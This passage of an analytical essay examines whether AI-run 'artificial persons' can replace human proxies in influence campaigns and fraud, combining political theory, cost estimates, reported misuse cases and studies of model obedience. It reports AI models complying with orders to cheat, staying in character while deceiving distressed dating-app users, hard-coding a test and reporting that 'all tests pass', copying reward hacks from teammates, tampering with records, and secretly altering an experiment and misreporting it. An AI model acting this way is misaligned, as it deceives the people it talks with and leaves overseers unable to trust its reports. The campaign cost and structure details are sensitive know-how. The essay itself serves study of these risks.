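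China's government has used far more people. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district in southern China. They identified more than 43,000 posts written to order and estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million a year nationwide. People in China call the writers the "50-cent party", after the sum they supposedly earn per post, but King and colleagues found no evidence of such payments. Nearly all the writers they identified worked for government offices and apparently posted as part of their duties.

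This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty of hiring proxies, because the state already employs the writers, knows a good deal about them and can damage their careers. Most of the posts praised the country or marked patriotic occasions, and hardly any argued with critics. King and colleagues take this to be a deliberate strategy of distraction. Officials can write such posts between other tasks, without the skill or commitment they would need to confide in a widower for six weeks. The figure of 448 million therefore shows that human proxies can produce posts in enormous numbers, but it does not show that anyone could recruit enough people to maintain friendships on that scale.

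### Rulers and their helpers

Political philosophers noticed long ago that governments depend on the people who carry out their orders. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in the 1550s, the French lawyer Étienne de la Boétie asked why whole nations obey one man. He answered that a tyrant has five or six favourites who share in the plunder, 600 people who profit under them, 6,000 who profit under the 600, and so on down until millions have some stake in the regime. He did not think guards explained the obedience, and remarked that Roman emperors were more often killed by their own archers than saved by them.

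David Hume made the point more generally in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that the governed are always stronger than their governors, so governors have only opinion to rely on. A despot might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he has to lead his soldiers "like men, by their opinion". Hume thought fear could not be the foundation of a tyrant's power, since one man's bodily strength can subdue only a few people, and people fear a tyrant because they expect others to obey him.

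The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on this dependence. In *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, Sharp (1990) names six sources of a ruler's power: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs, material resources, and sanctions. All six require cooperation, and the ruler can fall if enough subjects withdraw it. Even punishment needs police willing to inflict it. In another work, excerpted by the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict (2016), Sharp includes paid "helpers" and agents among those whose cooperation the ruler needs.

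Sharp adds that rulers need more assistance as their control becomes more extensive and detailed. A government can collect taxes with a modest number of officials, but to guide each citizen's opinions through a personal friend, it would need a large part of the population to befriend the rest, and it would have to keep those friends loyal to the government.

Hannah Arendt thought that machines might one day free rulers from their dependence on human proxies. *Reflections on Violence* (Arendt, 1969) distinguishes power, which people have when they act together, from violence, which relies on implements. Power always needs numbers, while violence can to some extent do without them. Even a totalitarian ruler, however, needs secret police and informers, and Arendt notes that in the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 weapons changed hands within hours once soldiers stopped obeying. Only robot soldiers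 could end this dependence, by eliminating "the human factor completely" and perhaps letting one man with a button destroy anyone he pleased.

Roger Berkowitz, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), applies the remark to drones. He concedes that a tyrant would still depend on people to build, program and maintain them. But he thinks a programmer can justify that job far more easily than a secret policeman can justify arresting dissenters. In the wage equation, machines reduce both the number of helpers and the moral discomfort each wants to be paid for. Berkowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and Total Domination* (2022) extends Arendt's warning to AI.

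Arendt was writing about violence, and artificial persons cannot use physical force. They could do some of the work of informers and paid persuaders, but a ruler would still need police, tax collectors and soldiers, at least until machines did those jobs too. Artificial persons would let a ruler shape public opinion, which in Hume's account keeps soldiers and subjects obedient, whereas a robot army would let him ignore it. Arendt defines power as people acting together, so artificial persons could add to a ruler's power only by winning over real people.

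### How far conscience holds people back

Human proxies have consciences and can refuse, but this has not reliably protected the public. The Tuskegee study went on for about 25 years after penicillin had become available, and the researchers published their results openly in medical journals. At least 26 of the FBI's 28 hair examiners gave misleading testimony. La Boétie observed that a tyrant's favourites not only obey him but also try to guess what he wants before he asks. An operator with such proxies may not need to give incriminating orders.

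Refusing is also harder than Sharp's theory suggests. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objects that Sharp divides society too neatly into rulers and subjects. In a bureaucracy almost everyone has both superiors and subordinates, and routines are hard to escape. Workers who might walk out together differ in pay, status, sex and ethnicity, and many gain something from the system that exploits them. An employer can usually replace the few who leave. If Carol resigns in disgust but tells no one what the company is doing, it loses one of its 1,000 proxies and hires another.

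Using a go-between can make people behave worse than they would on their own. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which participants either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired someone else to decide. Recipients got significantly less when participants delegated the choice, and in many cases almost nothing. Participants hired repeatedly, so they could drop a go-between who had been too generous. Hamman and colleagues suggest that people delegate partly to avoid direct responsibility for selfish or unethical behaviour. A manager who would never befriend a widower to cheat him might, without much thought, sign a "community outreach" contract that pays someone else to do it.

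The person who does the work may not feel the discomfort that the manager avoids. Szymczak (2026) tested something close to this in an experiment where hired participants chose how hard to work and whether to transfer money to or from a third party. They received a flat wage, and nobody could enforce the contract, so they could have been generous at their employer's expense. On average they took money from the third party, and those with more prosocial traits gave no more than the others. The contract's terms still influenced their choices. The ethical restraint in this experiment came from the employers, who showed some in the targets they set.

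Both sets of experiments involved splitting money, which is very different from deceiving a lonely man for six weeks. But they are evidence against any theory that a hired person's ordinary conscience reliably protects third parties. Many people may require little extra pay to do something they think is wrong, and they may require even less when an employer divides the work so that nobody feels responsible for the result.

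Coercion can almost entirely replace wages. Criminal gangs in South-East Asia lure people with offers of office work, take their passports and hold them in guarded compounds. The captives must befriend strangers online and talk them into romantic attachments or fake investments. The UN human rights office reported in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be held this way. These captives do much the same work as Ruth, and the gangs had reached this scale without relying on artificial persons.

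Captives have every reason to do the minimum, warn a target or run away, and the gangs respond with quotas, beatings and ransom demands. People who escape do talk, and journalists and governments have known about the compounds for years, but many compounds keep operating because corrupt officials or armed groups protect them. The leak calculation is therefore less reassuring, since an operator with enough local protection may survive exposure. The gangs still depend on other people. They can force captives to write to strangers, but they need willing guards and must pay them or win their loyalty in some other way.

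## How far artificial persons can be multiplied

Human proxies can work in very large numbers. The scam compounds of Myanmar and Cambodia may hold 220,000 people, and Chinese officials write hundreds of millions of posts a year. The third premise therefore holds only if artificial persons can multiply in some way that these workforces can't.

### Four kinds of scale

An operator may want to reach more targets, tailor messages to each one, keep relationships going for longer, or start sooner. Human proxies usually have to give up some of one to gain another. An official can reach thousands of readers with a patriotic post because nobody expects a reply. A captive in a scam compound writes to each target personally, but only to as many as one person can keep track of.

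Several operations described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) show how AI loosens these limits. Anthropic makes the Claude models and can see what its customers do with them. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 invented news websites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It registered the websites' domains within ten weeks and sometimes rewrote one story in opposite political directions for different audiences. The operation started quickly, had wide reach and tailored its content by country, but it formed no relationships with readers.

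A group that Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition movement, went much further with tailoring. It had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts. It also used the model to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran from 51,944 archived messages. One person reading a message every ten seconds would need 18 working days to read them all, so a small human team could have done the reading. Even this group did not always tailor its messages, and at one point it sent the same made-up news headline to more than 30 contacts.

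AI can write a persona's first thousand posts in an hour, but the posts have to appear over weeks or months, because a new account that immediately argues about politics looks suspicious. In Malaysia, a Turkish company's platform managed about 1,000 fake accounts on X and gave each a warm-up period of ordinary activity before using it.

### What a message costs

If human proxies are paid h per message, M messages cost hM. Artificial persons have a set-up cost F, for software and staff, plus a much smaller cost c per message, so M messages cost F + cM. The two methods cost the same when M = F / (h − c). Beyond that point artificial persons are cheaper, and the difference grows with each additional message.

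Suppose the company in the town wants every resident to receive 300 messages over six weeks, about seven a day, for a total of six million. In the last section, each of the 1,000 hired neighbours earned $2,300 a month, which is $3,450 for six weeks if a month has four weeks. Carol writes 6,000 messages to her 20 residents over the six weeks, so h is 57.5 cents a message.

AI providers charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Assume a capable model costs $3 per million tokens it reads and $15 per million it writes. Before each message from Ruth, the model reads its instructions, Ruth's invented life story, notes on the widower and his latest exchanges with her, say 10,000 tokens in all. Reading these costs 3 cents, 20 times as much as the 0.15 cents for writing a reply of 100 tokens, so c is 3.15 cents.

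If the software, the research on residents and the five employees cost $200,000, the company breaks even at about 368,000 messages, or 1,230 residents. The break-even point is higher with the wages from the last section, which rise with the number of people hired because the least scrupulous will work for less. At those wages, it is about 1,640 residents, who would otherwise require about 82 hired neighbours. For a smaller group, such as a town council and its friends, hiring people would be cheaper.

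For the whole town, artificial neighbours cost about a ninth as much as hired ones. But the fairer comparison is with hired neighbours who also have AI to draft their messages. Suppose they only read each draft and press send, getting through 240 messages an hour instead of Carol's 25.

| Who writes to the residents | People involved | Neighbours' wages | Set-up | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
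| Hired neighbours, by hand | 1,000 | $3,450,000 | none | none | $3,450,000 |
| Hired neighbours approving AI drafts | 110 | $362,000 | $200,000 | $189,000 | $751,000 |
| Artificial neighbours | 5 | none | $200,000 | $189,000 | $389,000 |

The first row leaves out the 111 supervisors and managers, so it understates the cost of the human workforce. Even so, 88 per cent of the possible saving comes from letting software write the messages, and only 12 per cent from removing the people who send them. An operator who keeps human proxies and gives them AI therefore gets most of the saving but still needs 110 people instead of five, a difference that matters more for secrecy than for money.

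If the model reread the entire conversation before every reply, doubling the length of the relationship would quadruple the cost of reading, because each message would be reread before every later reply. At 200 tokens per exchange, the reading for one resident would cost about $27 over 300 exchanges and $108 over 600. Summary notes keep the cost in proportion to the number of messages, but they lose details, and the widower may notice if Ruth forgets his late wife's name.

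The prices here are assumptions, and the set-up cost is the least certain. Even if the model cost ten times as much, artificial neighbours would cost about $2.1 million, still less than paying people to write by hand. But Schroeder and colleagues, in their study of Africa, warn against assuming that a campaign is cheap because its text is. Experiments have shown that small models on ordinary computers can cheaply produce short political messages in a persona's voice, but nobody has run comparable experiments on the cost of finding an audience for them.

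### The dating-app network

The best evidence of artificial persons holding conversations in large numbers comes from fraud. Anthropic found that an app studio based in China had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps aimed at users in the United States. The studio also used Claude to play many of the people on the apps, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 artificial persons talked with at least 25,000 people and produced about 2.36 million messages.

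Users swiped through a feed of possible matches. Matching and messaging used up a quota, which users could refill by buying coins, so the studio earned money by keeping them talking. The studio instructed the model never to admit that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Other software generated fake likes and visitors, and recorded which users were becoming suspicious. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some where users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

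On average, each artificial person dealt with about five users, and each user was involved in at most 94 messages, or nearly seven a day. If human writers each sent 60 messages an hour for eight hours a day, the studio would have needed about 350 of them on duty every day, or a staff of 490 working five-day weeks. (If the 2.36 million includes what users wrote, the figures are lower.) The fortnight's writing would have cost about $565,000 at the hourly equivalent of Carol's wage, and about $74,000 at the model price assumed for the town.

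A staff of 350 is no larger than the Internet Research Agency's and much smaller than those of the scam compounds, so human proxies could have done all this. But an app studio did it without guards, dormitories or hundreds of paid writers.

The studio still needed people, so it recruited gig workers by invitation and mixed their profiles into the feed, at about one real person to three artificial ones. The workers made live video calls, where AI agents seldom pass as people, and followed users back on social media. This persuaded users that the app was genuine. When no worker was free, the studio's software sometimes played a pre-recorded video, which couldn't answer users' questions.

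The workers also sent messages but wrote almost none of them themselves. A weaker AI model offered three replies and the worker tapped one, which stopped Claude from answering automatically. The studio paid for each message, call and follow.

If the ratio of one to three held across the whole network, it had 4,700 artificial people and about 1,600 real ones, several times the 350 writers whom AI replaced. Many of the 1,600 probably worked only a few minutes a day, so the studio saved a lot of labour. But it did not use fewer people, and each of them had some chance to see how the app worked.

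### Swarms and the campaigns of 2026

A larger operation also needs more management. If the town's artificial neighbours send six million messages in six weeks, each of the five employees is responsible for about 28,600 a day. To read them all in an eight-hour day, an employee would have to read about one every second. The employees can write a plan and look at samples, but they can't supervise the conversations.

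They could treat the neighbours as centrally managed personas. Each would have its own name and style, but the employees would decide every Monday what they would all argue. If residents began to worry about something new on Tuesday, the neighbours would keep following Monday's plan.

An AI swarm would make that decision itself. In Science, Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms of agents that adapt to the people around them and periodically synchronise with a central node. Suppose the widower tells Ruth that he is afraid of appearing in court. Ruth's agent could record this in a shared memory, and 50 other neighbours could try different stories about witnesses who were miserable in court. The version that worked best would spread to the rest, and a new neighbour might contact the widower's sister, all without an employee having thought of it. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to run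 millions of such small experiments, far faster than people could.

In the later study of Africa, Schroeder and colleagues call a group of agents a swarm only if the agents keep their identities or roles over time, adapt, and divide tasks among themselves with some independence from their operator. They exclude accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule and people who use AI to run many accounts, so even thousands of fake accounts may not qualify. The dating-app personas had lasting identities, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they learned from one another or divided up the work, so the largest documented case of artificial persons in conversation was probably not a swarm.

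In September 2026 the New York Times reported on campaigns that came closer. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) reports that operators in Iran, China and Israel built agents from Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring their use. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false political posts. US officials, speaking anonymously, said this was one of the first times such agents had handled every stage of a campaign, from creating accounts to coordinating messages. The article describes the campaigns as crude.

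A month earlier, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had published details that allow a partial check. A reprint of the newspaper article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), says that the Iranian accounts had nearly 80,000 followers, posed as ordinary Americans, and tagged journalists and politicians. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes what is apparently the same network, with 35 accounts on Meta's platforms and about 79,400 followers. Meta mentions only that some of the network's content was AI-generated. If the officials are right that agents ran the accounts, the campaign is good evidence that agents can work autonomously. It is weak evidence of scale, because a few people could run 35 accounts by hand, although the network may also have had accounts on X and TikTok.

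The campaign by IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, was larger. A US security official said that its agents created thousands of accounts, which commented on the Israeli election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The Jerusalem Post's *State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises a different account from the company's co-founder, Maor Sellek. He said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts for defensive research, that only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents' comments had little success. His low numbers need some caution, because a company accused of manipulating an election has reason to play down its results. Posting on both sides is consistent with an experiment, but also with an attempt to stir up conflict.

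Meta also removed 1,259 Facebook and Instagram accounts belonging to another Israeli operation, which seems to have served paying clients. Its automated accounts used AI to write comments that fitted each post, and left most of them under the operation's own posts to make its main accounts look popular. Simulating a crowd in this way is much easier than forming many friendships.

A month after the newspaper article, Schroeder and colleagues still saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale. This is compatible with the article, because an agent that opens an account, writes posts and coordinates them has automated every stage of a campaign but may still be following a plan that a person wrote. The public reporting shows that operators no longer need staff for each separate step, but it doesn't show agents changing the plan or redistributing work in response to what they learned.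 The officials' evidence, which is not public, may show more.

### What does not multiply

Fake accounts can be produced in bulk, but they tend to be caught together. Meta disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan and stored for scammers to use later. A program had apparently generated their Hindi names, many of which no Hindi speaker could pronounce. Another network had more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, and a disproportionate number of them ran on a few devices, so investigators could remove half a million almost as easily as one. Better software will avoid unpronounceable names, but 1,000 artificial neighbours run from one office will always have something in common.

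IntelEye's experience gives a rough idea of the cost. If an account costs $5 and one in ten works, the company in the town would spend $50,000 to get 1,000 working accounts. Giving each resident a separate artificial neighbour would take 20,000 working accounts and cost $1 million, more than five times the bill for the model. Five neighbours per resident would cost $5 million in accounts alone, more than the wages of 1,000 hired neighbours.

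The residents would notice long before that. A town with 20,000 adults can't have 100,000 vocal newcomers, and even 1,000 would be one for every 20 real adults. An operator targeting a whole country can add more artificial persons before people notice, but a false neighbour, colleague or fellow parishioner has to fit into a community whose members roughly know its size.

Some tasks require an identity that a bank or government has checked. Meta reports that scammers now use AI at every stage but have not fully automated their work. According to Meta, they still have trouble setting up companies that can plausibly receive money, moving funds without alarming the victim and laundering the proceeds. Meta has an interest in saying that its defences hold, but these obstacles come mostly from banks. They would hinder the town's company less because it wants signatures, not payments.

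Artificial persons have no bodies, so meetings in person limit how far they can be multiplied. Carol has 240 working hours for 20 residents, or 12 hours for each. Suppose each resident expects to meet the new friend once, and the meeting takes an hour including travel. AI could take over the other 11 hours, but the company would still need 84 full-time people to provide the 20,000 hours of meetings for 20,000 residents. Under Amdahl's law in computer science, if a fraction s of a job can't be sped up, the whole job can become at most 1/s times faster. Here s is one twelfth, so the same number of people can reach at most 12 times as many residents, even if the messages cost nothing.

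Local knowledge is harder to measure. Schroeder and colleagues note that models perform much worse in many African languages than in English, and that a grammatical sentence may still be politically clumsy. They expect operators to get around this by hiring local people or writing in a regional or colonial language. The weakness also affects defenders, because the software that should catch fake accounts has been trained on little text in these languages.

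Russian operators still pay for local help despite years of practice. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* mentions freelance social media managers who unknowingly worked for them. In 2026 Meta removed a network run from France and Spain that probably served Russian clients through freelancers. The network had 38 accounts and Pages and spent about $21,400 on advertising. About 184,200 accounts followed its Pages, which used local brands for audiences in France and seven African countries.

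Another Russian network relied more on artificial persons. It invented a think tank, the International Burke Institute, and staffed it with analysts and former officials who had AI-generated faces, biographies and videos. The network spent about $6,400 on advertising, after which its Pages had about 200 followers and its Instagram accounts about 200 more. The two networks differed in too many ways to fairly compare people with artificial persons, but the second shows that an operator can invent as many experts as it likes and still attract few followers.

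Human attention is the scarcest of these resources, and AI does not add to it. If the widower spends a minute on each of Ruth's seven messages a day, five artificial friends who write as often as she does will take up 35 minutes. A law firm that wants him to keep his claim can send artificial friends too. Each friend then gets a smaller share of his evening, however persuasive its messages might be.

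The third premise therefore holds for written conversation. With a few employees, an operator can maintain tens of thousands of personal exchanges that would otherwise take hundreds of writers. The premise fails where the work requires a verified identity, a live appearance or a place in a community. In those cases, the operator can only increase how much each human proxy can do.

### Real people posting artificial words

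A campaign can leave the accounts to real people and automate only what they say. Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026), in *Puppets or partners?*, call this "cyborg propaganda". Botnets and troll farms both use fake identities, but a botnet automates its text, while a troll farm's staff write it. In cyborg propaganda the identities are real and AI writes the text. Readers know who is posting but wrongly assume that the posters reached their opinions independently.

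The campaign runs through a central app. An organiser, or software that follows the news, selects a tax bill for supporters to attack. An AI model writes thousands of different posts, using each supporter's earlier posts to imitate their vocabulary and rhythm. Each supporter gets a phone alert with a finished post and can publish it with two taps. The app then measures which posts did well and adjusts the next instruction. No two posts need to share a sentence, whereas repeated wording exposed older campaigns.

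Parts of this system have existed for years. Kunst and colleagues trace it to Act.IL, an app that organised volunteers to spread political messages until 2022. Greenfly, a commercial tool, is advertised as able to "synchronize an army of advocates". They treat such advertising as evidence of what companies offer, not of what their customers have done. They have firmer evidence for LogiVote, a platform that writes individual comments for users to post from their own accounts, because investigative reporters confirmed that it had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

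Cyborg propaganda, in which real people post messages written by a model, avoids most of the limits on artificial persons. Real supporters have old accounts, friends who know their faces, and local knowledge that a model doesn't have to invent. Legal intervention is also slower when citizens choose to post something. But the operator now has to recruit everyone who publishes the posts, and finding 5,000 willing supporters may take years, even though a model can produce 5,000 versions of a message in minutes.

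Kunst and colleagues expect organisers to ease this bottleneck by rewarding users for information about their friends and neighbours. The app can match these people's names with public voter registers and suggest whom to recruit next. Each new member may bring in others, so the network can grow quickly at first, but growth slows once it has reached most of the people who might join.

In the town, 200 residents who post the company's messages under their own names might be more effective than 1,000 artificial neighbours. Artificial neighbours start with no connections, while 200 residents with 100 local contacts each start with up to 20,000, although many will overlap. But to find 200 willing residents, the company would have to approach far more people, and everyone who refused would know that somebody was recruiting.

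## Whether artificial persons obey better than people do

Suppose a hospital publishes a study one evening linking the town's pollution to lung disease. The company wants all its neighbours to change their message by breakfast: they should stop mentioning the older, reassuring studies and talk instead about a clinic it has decided to fund. With artificial neighbours, one employee rewrites a page of instructions, and each neighbour follows the new line from its next message. With hired neighbours, 100 supervisors have to phone ten people each. Carol, one of the hired neighbours, may miss the call or get the details of the clinic wrong. She may also read the study, think of the widower's cough and take him a copy.

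The fourth premise is that artificial persons do what the operator wants more reliably than human proxies do, and keep the operator's secrets better. In the town, this premise covers six things the company would want.

| What the company wants | 1,000 hired neighbours | 1,000 artificial neighbours, at their best |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity to instructions | Varies with effort, memory and conscience | Each follows the written instructions |
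| Uniformity | Each tells the story differently, and some get it wrong | All work from the same page |
| Instant revision | A night of phone calls, after which old habits linger | A few minutes |
| Complete records | Copies of messages, but nothing said over coffee | Every message to every resident |
| No private interests | They want money, friends and a clear conscience | They want nothing from the town |
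| Silence afterwards | Any of them can talk for the rest of their lives | The company can delete them |

Anthropic found that some influence operations kept their instructions in files and reused them almost word for word across hundreds of sessions with Claude. The people producing the content didn't need to coordinate or even know of one another, so each had less to reveal. But the right-hand column of the table describes an ideal, and the evidence supports some rows much better than others.

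### Orders to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared the obedience of people and models directly. Participants in its game saw ten die rolls and reported them, earning one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. In one study, 390 people wrote instructions for someone else to report the rolls on their behalf. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people and to OpenAI's GPT-4. The people given instructions could earn 5 cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them about 40 cents.

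People and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96 per cent of the time. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time and people 42 per cent, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research. In a second game, participants reported their earnings and paid a 35 per cent tax to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from the charity. Compliance with fully dishonest instructions fell to 61 per cent for GPT-4 and 26 per cent for people. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also complied with such instructions more than half the time in both games.

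Köbis and colleagues attribute the gap to moral discomfort, which the company would have to compensate Carol for as part of her wage but wouldn't have to compensate a model for. The human figures probably overstate how much resistance the company would meet, because participants gave up only 40 cents to keep a clear conscience, while Carol would give up $2,300 a month. Szymczak's participants, who were paid a wage, showed little resistance. The company would also try to recruit people who were willing to deceive. If 42 per cent of candidates were willing, it would have to approach about 2,400 people to fill 1,000 posts, and nearly 1,400 of them would turn the job down knowing what it was.

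People seem readier to get a machine to cheat if they don't have to spell out the cheating. In the experiments, 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, but only about 15 per cent chose full accuracy when they delegated the reports to a machine by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". When they gave written instructions for the die game, they asked machines for no more cheating than they asked of people. An executive could likewise set the artificial neighbours a target for dropped claims without writing down a lie, and then deny having ordered any deception. But the agents would be choosing the lies, so the company would have less control over what they said.

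Köbis and colleagues tried to make the models more honest with three warnings, each tested in two positions. General reminders about fairness had little effect on most of the models in the die game. A flat ban on misreporting, added to the end of the instruction itself, worked best. This doesn't help the residents much, because the company writes the instructions and has no reason to add a ban.

### Newer models refuse more, but not all of them

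These models date from 2023 and 2024. By 2026, obedience depended heavily on which model an operator used. Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, put 16 models in charge of monitoring staff messages at a fictional financial firm. An employee finds evidence of fraud, goes to meet the chief executive in the basement and then messages a colleague that he is trapped and bleeding. The chief executive tells the model that he has dealt with the employee "permanently" and orders it to delete the employee's messages. Each model was run ten times. Seven deleted the messages in every run, and four never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the injured man every time.

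Eleven of the 16 models therefore did the same thing in every run. Among 1,000 hired neighbours, some will balk at an order, and the company can't easily tell beforehand which ones. It can learn a good deal about 1,000 copies of one model from a few trials. But a refusal may affect all 1,000 copies at once, whereas Carol's resignation leaves 999 colleagues at work. Rivasseau repeated a single scenario, so the models might be less predictable across thousands of different conversations.

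Models' compliance varies by a similar amount when they are asked for propaganda. Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, took claims from current Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns and asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting them. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated the claim at full strength or stronger in 9 per cent of its responses, and Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral, did so in 91 per cent. The strictest models' low compliance partly reflected a general caution about politics, as Haiku complied with only 70 per cent of requests about harmless political facts. Newer models are not always stricter, as Claude Opus 5 complied 13 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for its predecessor.

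A model can also accept the job without doing what the operator asked. The three Ministral models made the claim more harmful in over 60 per cent of responses, for instance by adding an invented accusation about "turning deadly pathogens into weapons". OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a post every time but toned the claim down in 35 per cent of cases. A company worried about lawsuits might find the exaggerating model more troublesome than the cautious one, because a model posing as a neighbour could turn "the company is funding a clinic" into "the company will pay your medical bills", a promise that a court might take seriously.

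On extreme subjects such as radicalisation, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests to persuade, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them. The stricter models would do little to protect the residents of the town, because most of what Ruth writes to the widower is small talk about gardens and grandchildren, which contains nothing for a model to refuse. Even Claude, one of the stricter models, kept up the deception for the dating-app studio.

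### Shirking and drift

Models can shirk too, as Carol might if the company paid her by the message. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 attempts at programming tasks in which a test contradicted the assignment. In one task it added a line that returned the expected answer for that test alone, then reported that "all tests pass successfully". Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cheated in 83 of 120 attempts but openly explained the conflict in 70 of those. When the researchers described dilemmas and asked what the models would do, Kimi never chose a shortcut in 200 answers, and Gemini chose one twice. Across seven models under different kinds of pressure, what a model said it would do had almost no relation to what it did. The company would therefore learn as little from interviewing a model as from interviewing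 Carol, but it can test the model in a thousand trial conversations before using it.

Large groups of agents can also start disobeying their instructions together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, though their instructions forbade it. When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. When agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work, 94 per cent of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted then cheated.

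Correcting the record reduced copying but did not stop it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for other agents. The overall cheating rate rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings.

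The same could happen in the town if the artificial neighbours form a swarm with a shared memory. Suppose the company forbids them to promise anyone money. One of them promises a resident $500 anyway, the resident drops the claim, and the software records a success. Other artificial neighbours then find the promise among the methods that worked. By the time one of the five employees notices, hundreds of residents may have a written offer the company never approved.

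Vaid's results come only from programming, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Hired neighbours might well copy one another's shortcuts too, and Vaid compares the agents to people who break rules after seeing others do so. Drift therefore makes artificial persons less obedient in large groups than tests on single agents suggest, but not less obedient than people.

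The company could keep its artificial neighbours apart so that they could not copy one another. But then they could not share what they had learned about the widower's fear of court, and such sharing was the main reason to use a swarm.

### Divided loyalties

An artificial neighbour has no rent to pay and no cousin among the claimants, but its maker has trained it to favour some things and avoid others. These tendencies can interfere with an operator's plans, as Carol's conscience can. Some of them reflect the maker's political circumstances. Quelle and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, promoted 96 per cent of harmless political claims but only 18 per cent of accurate claims critical of China. Kimi K3 showed a similar drop, partly because a filter run by its maker, Moonshot, blocked 55 of 200 such requests before the model could answer. A group campaigning against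 the Chinese government could not rely on either model, even if it obeyed on other subjects.

A model may even act against its user. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a fictional founder is closing down his company and hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from the investors. He asks an AI agent on his laptop to send them a misleading figure and later to remove the payment from the accounts. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in every run, GPT-5.5 in 13 runs, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

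In another run, GPT-5.5 sent the misleading figure, discovered the payment and passed the evidence to the lawyer handling the closure. It also warned investors not to rely on the founder's notice, after he had told it to stop. The same model could therefore help an operator with a fraud on one occasion and expose it on another. In a different scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment at an AI laboratory and secretly altered it in 11 of 20 runs. In one of these, it reported a routine success and admitted the change only when asked directly. The 11 other models made one such change in 220 runs.

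Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios until they found failures, so their failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The cases still undermine two rows of the table, because a machine can leak information, and the operator's record of what its agents did may be wrong if the agents write it.

### Providers and other watchers

An operator who uses a commercial model also lets the model's provider see the work. Social media companies usually see an influence operation once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic can sometimes see one while the operator is still choosing targets and drafting material. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so three Iranian operations tried to hide their locations. But their users repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institutions they belonged to and what their roles were, which helped Anthropic trace them to state propaganda bodies. One wrote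 that cultural attachés ought "not to be the narrator, but the director". The company in the town can tell Carol that she works for a residents' association, but people seem to be less guarded with software.

Anthropic can't see what an operation does with content after it leaves Claude, and it doesn't always catch operations early. One operator in Bangladesh obtained at least 1,500 invented headlines and 300 false stories before Anthropic banned his accounts. But a ban can silence all 1,000 artificial neighbours in the same minute.

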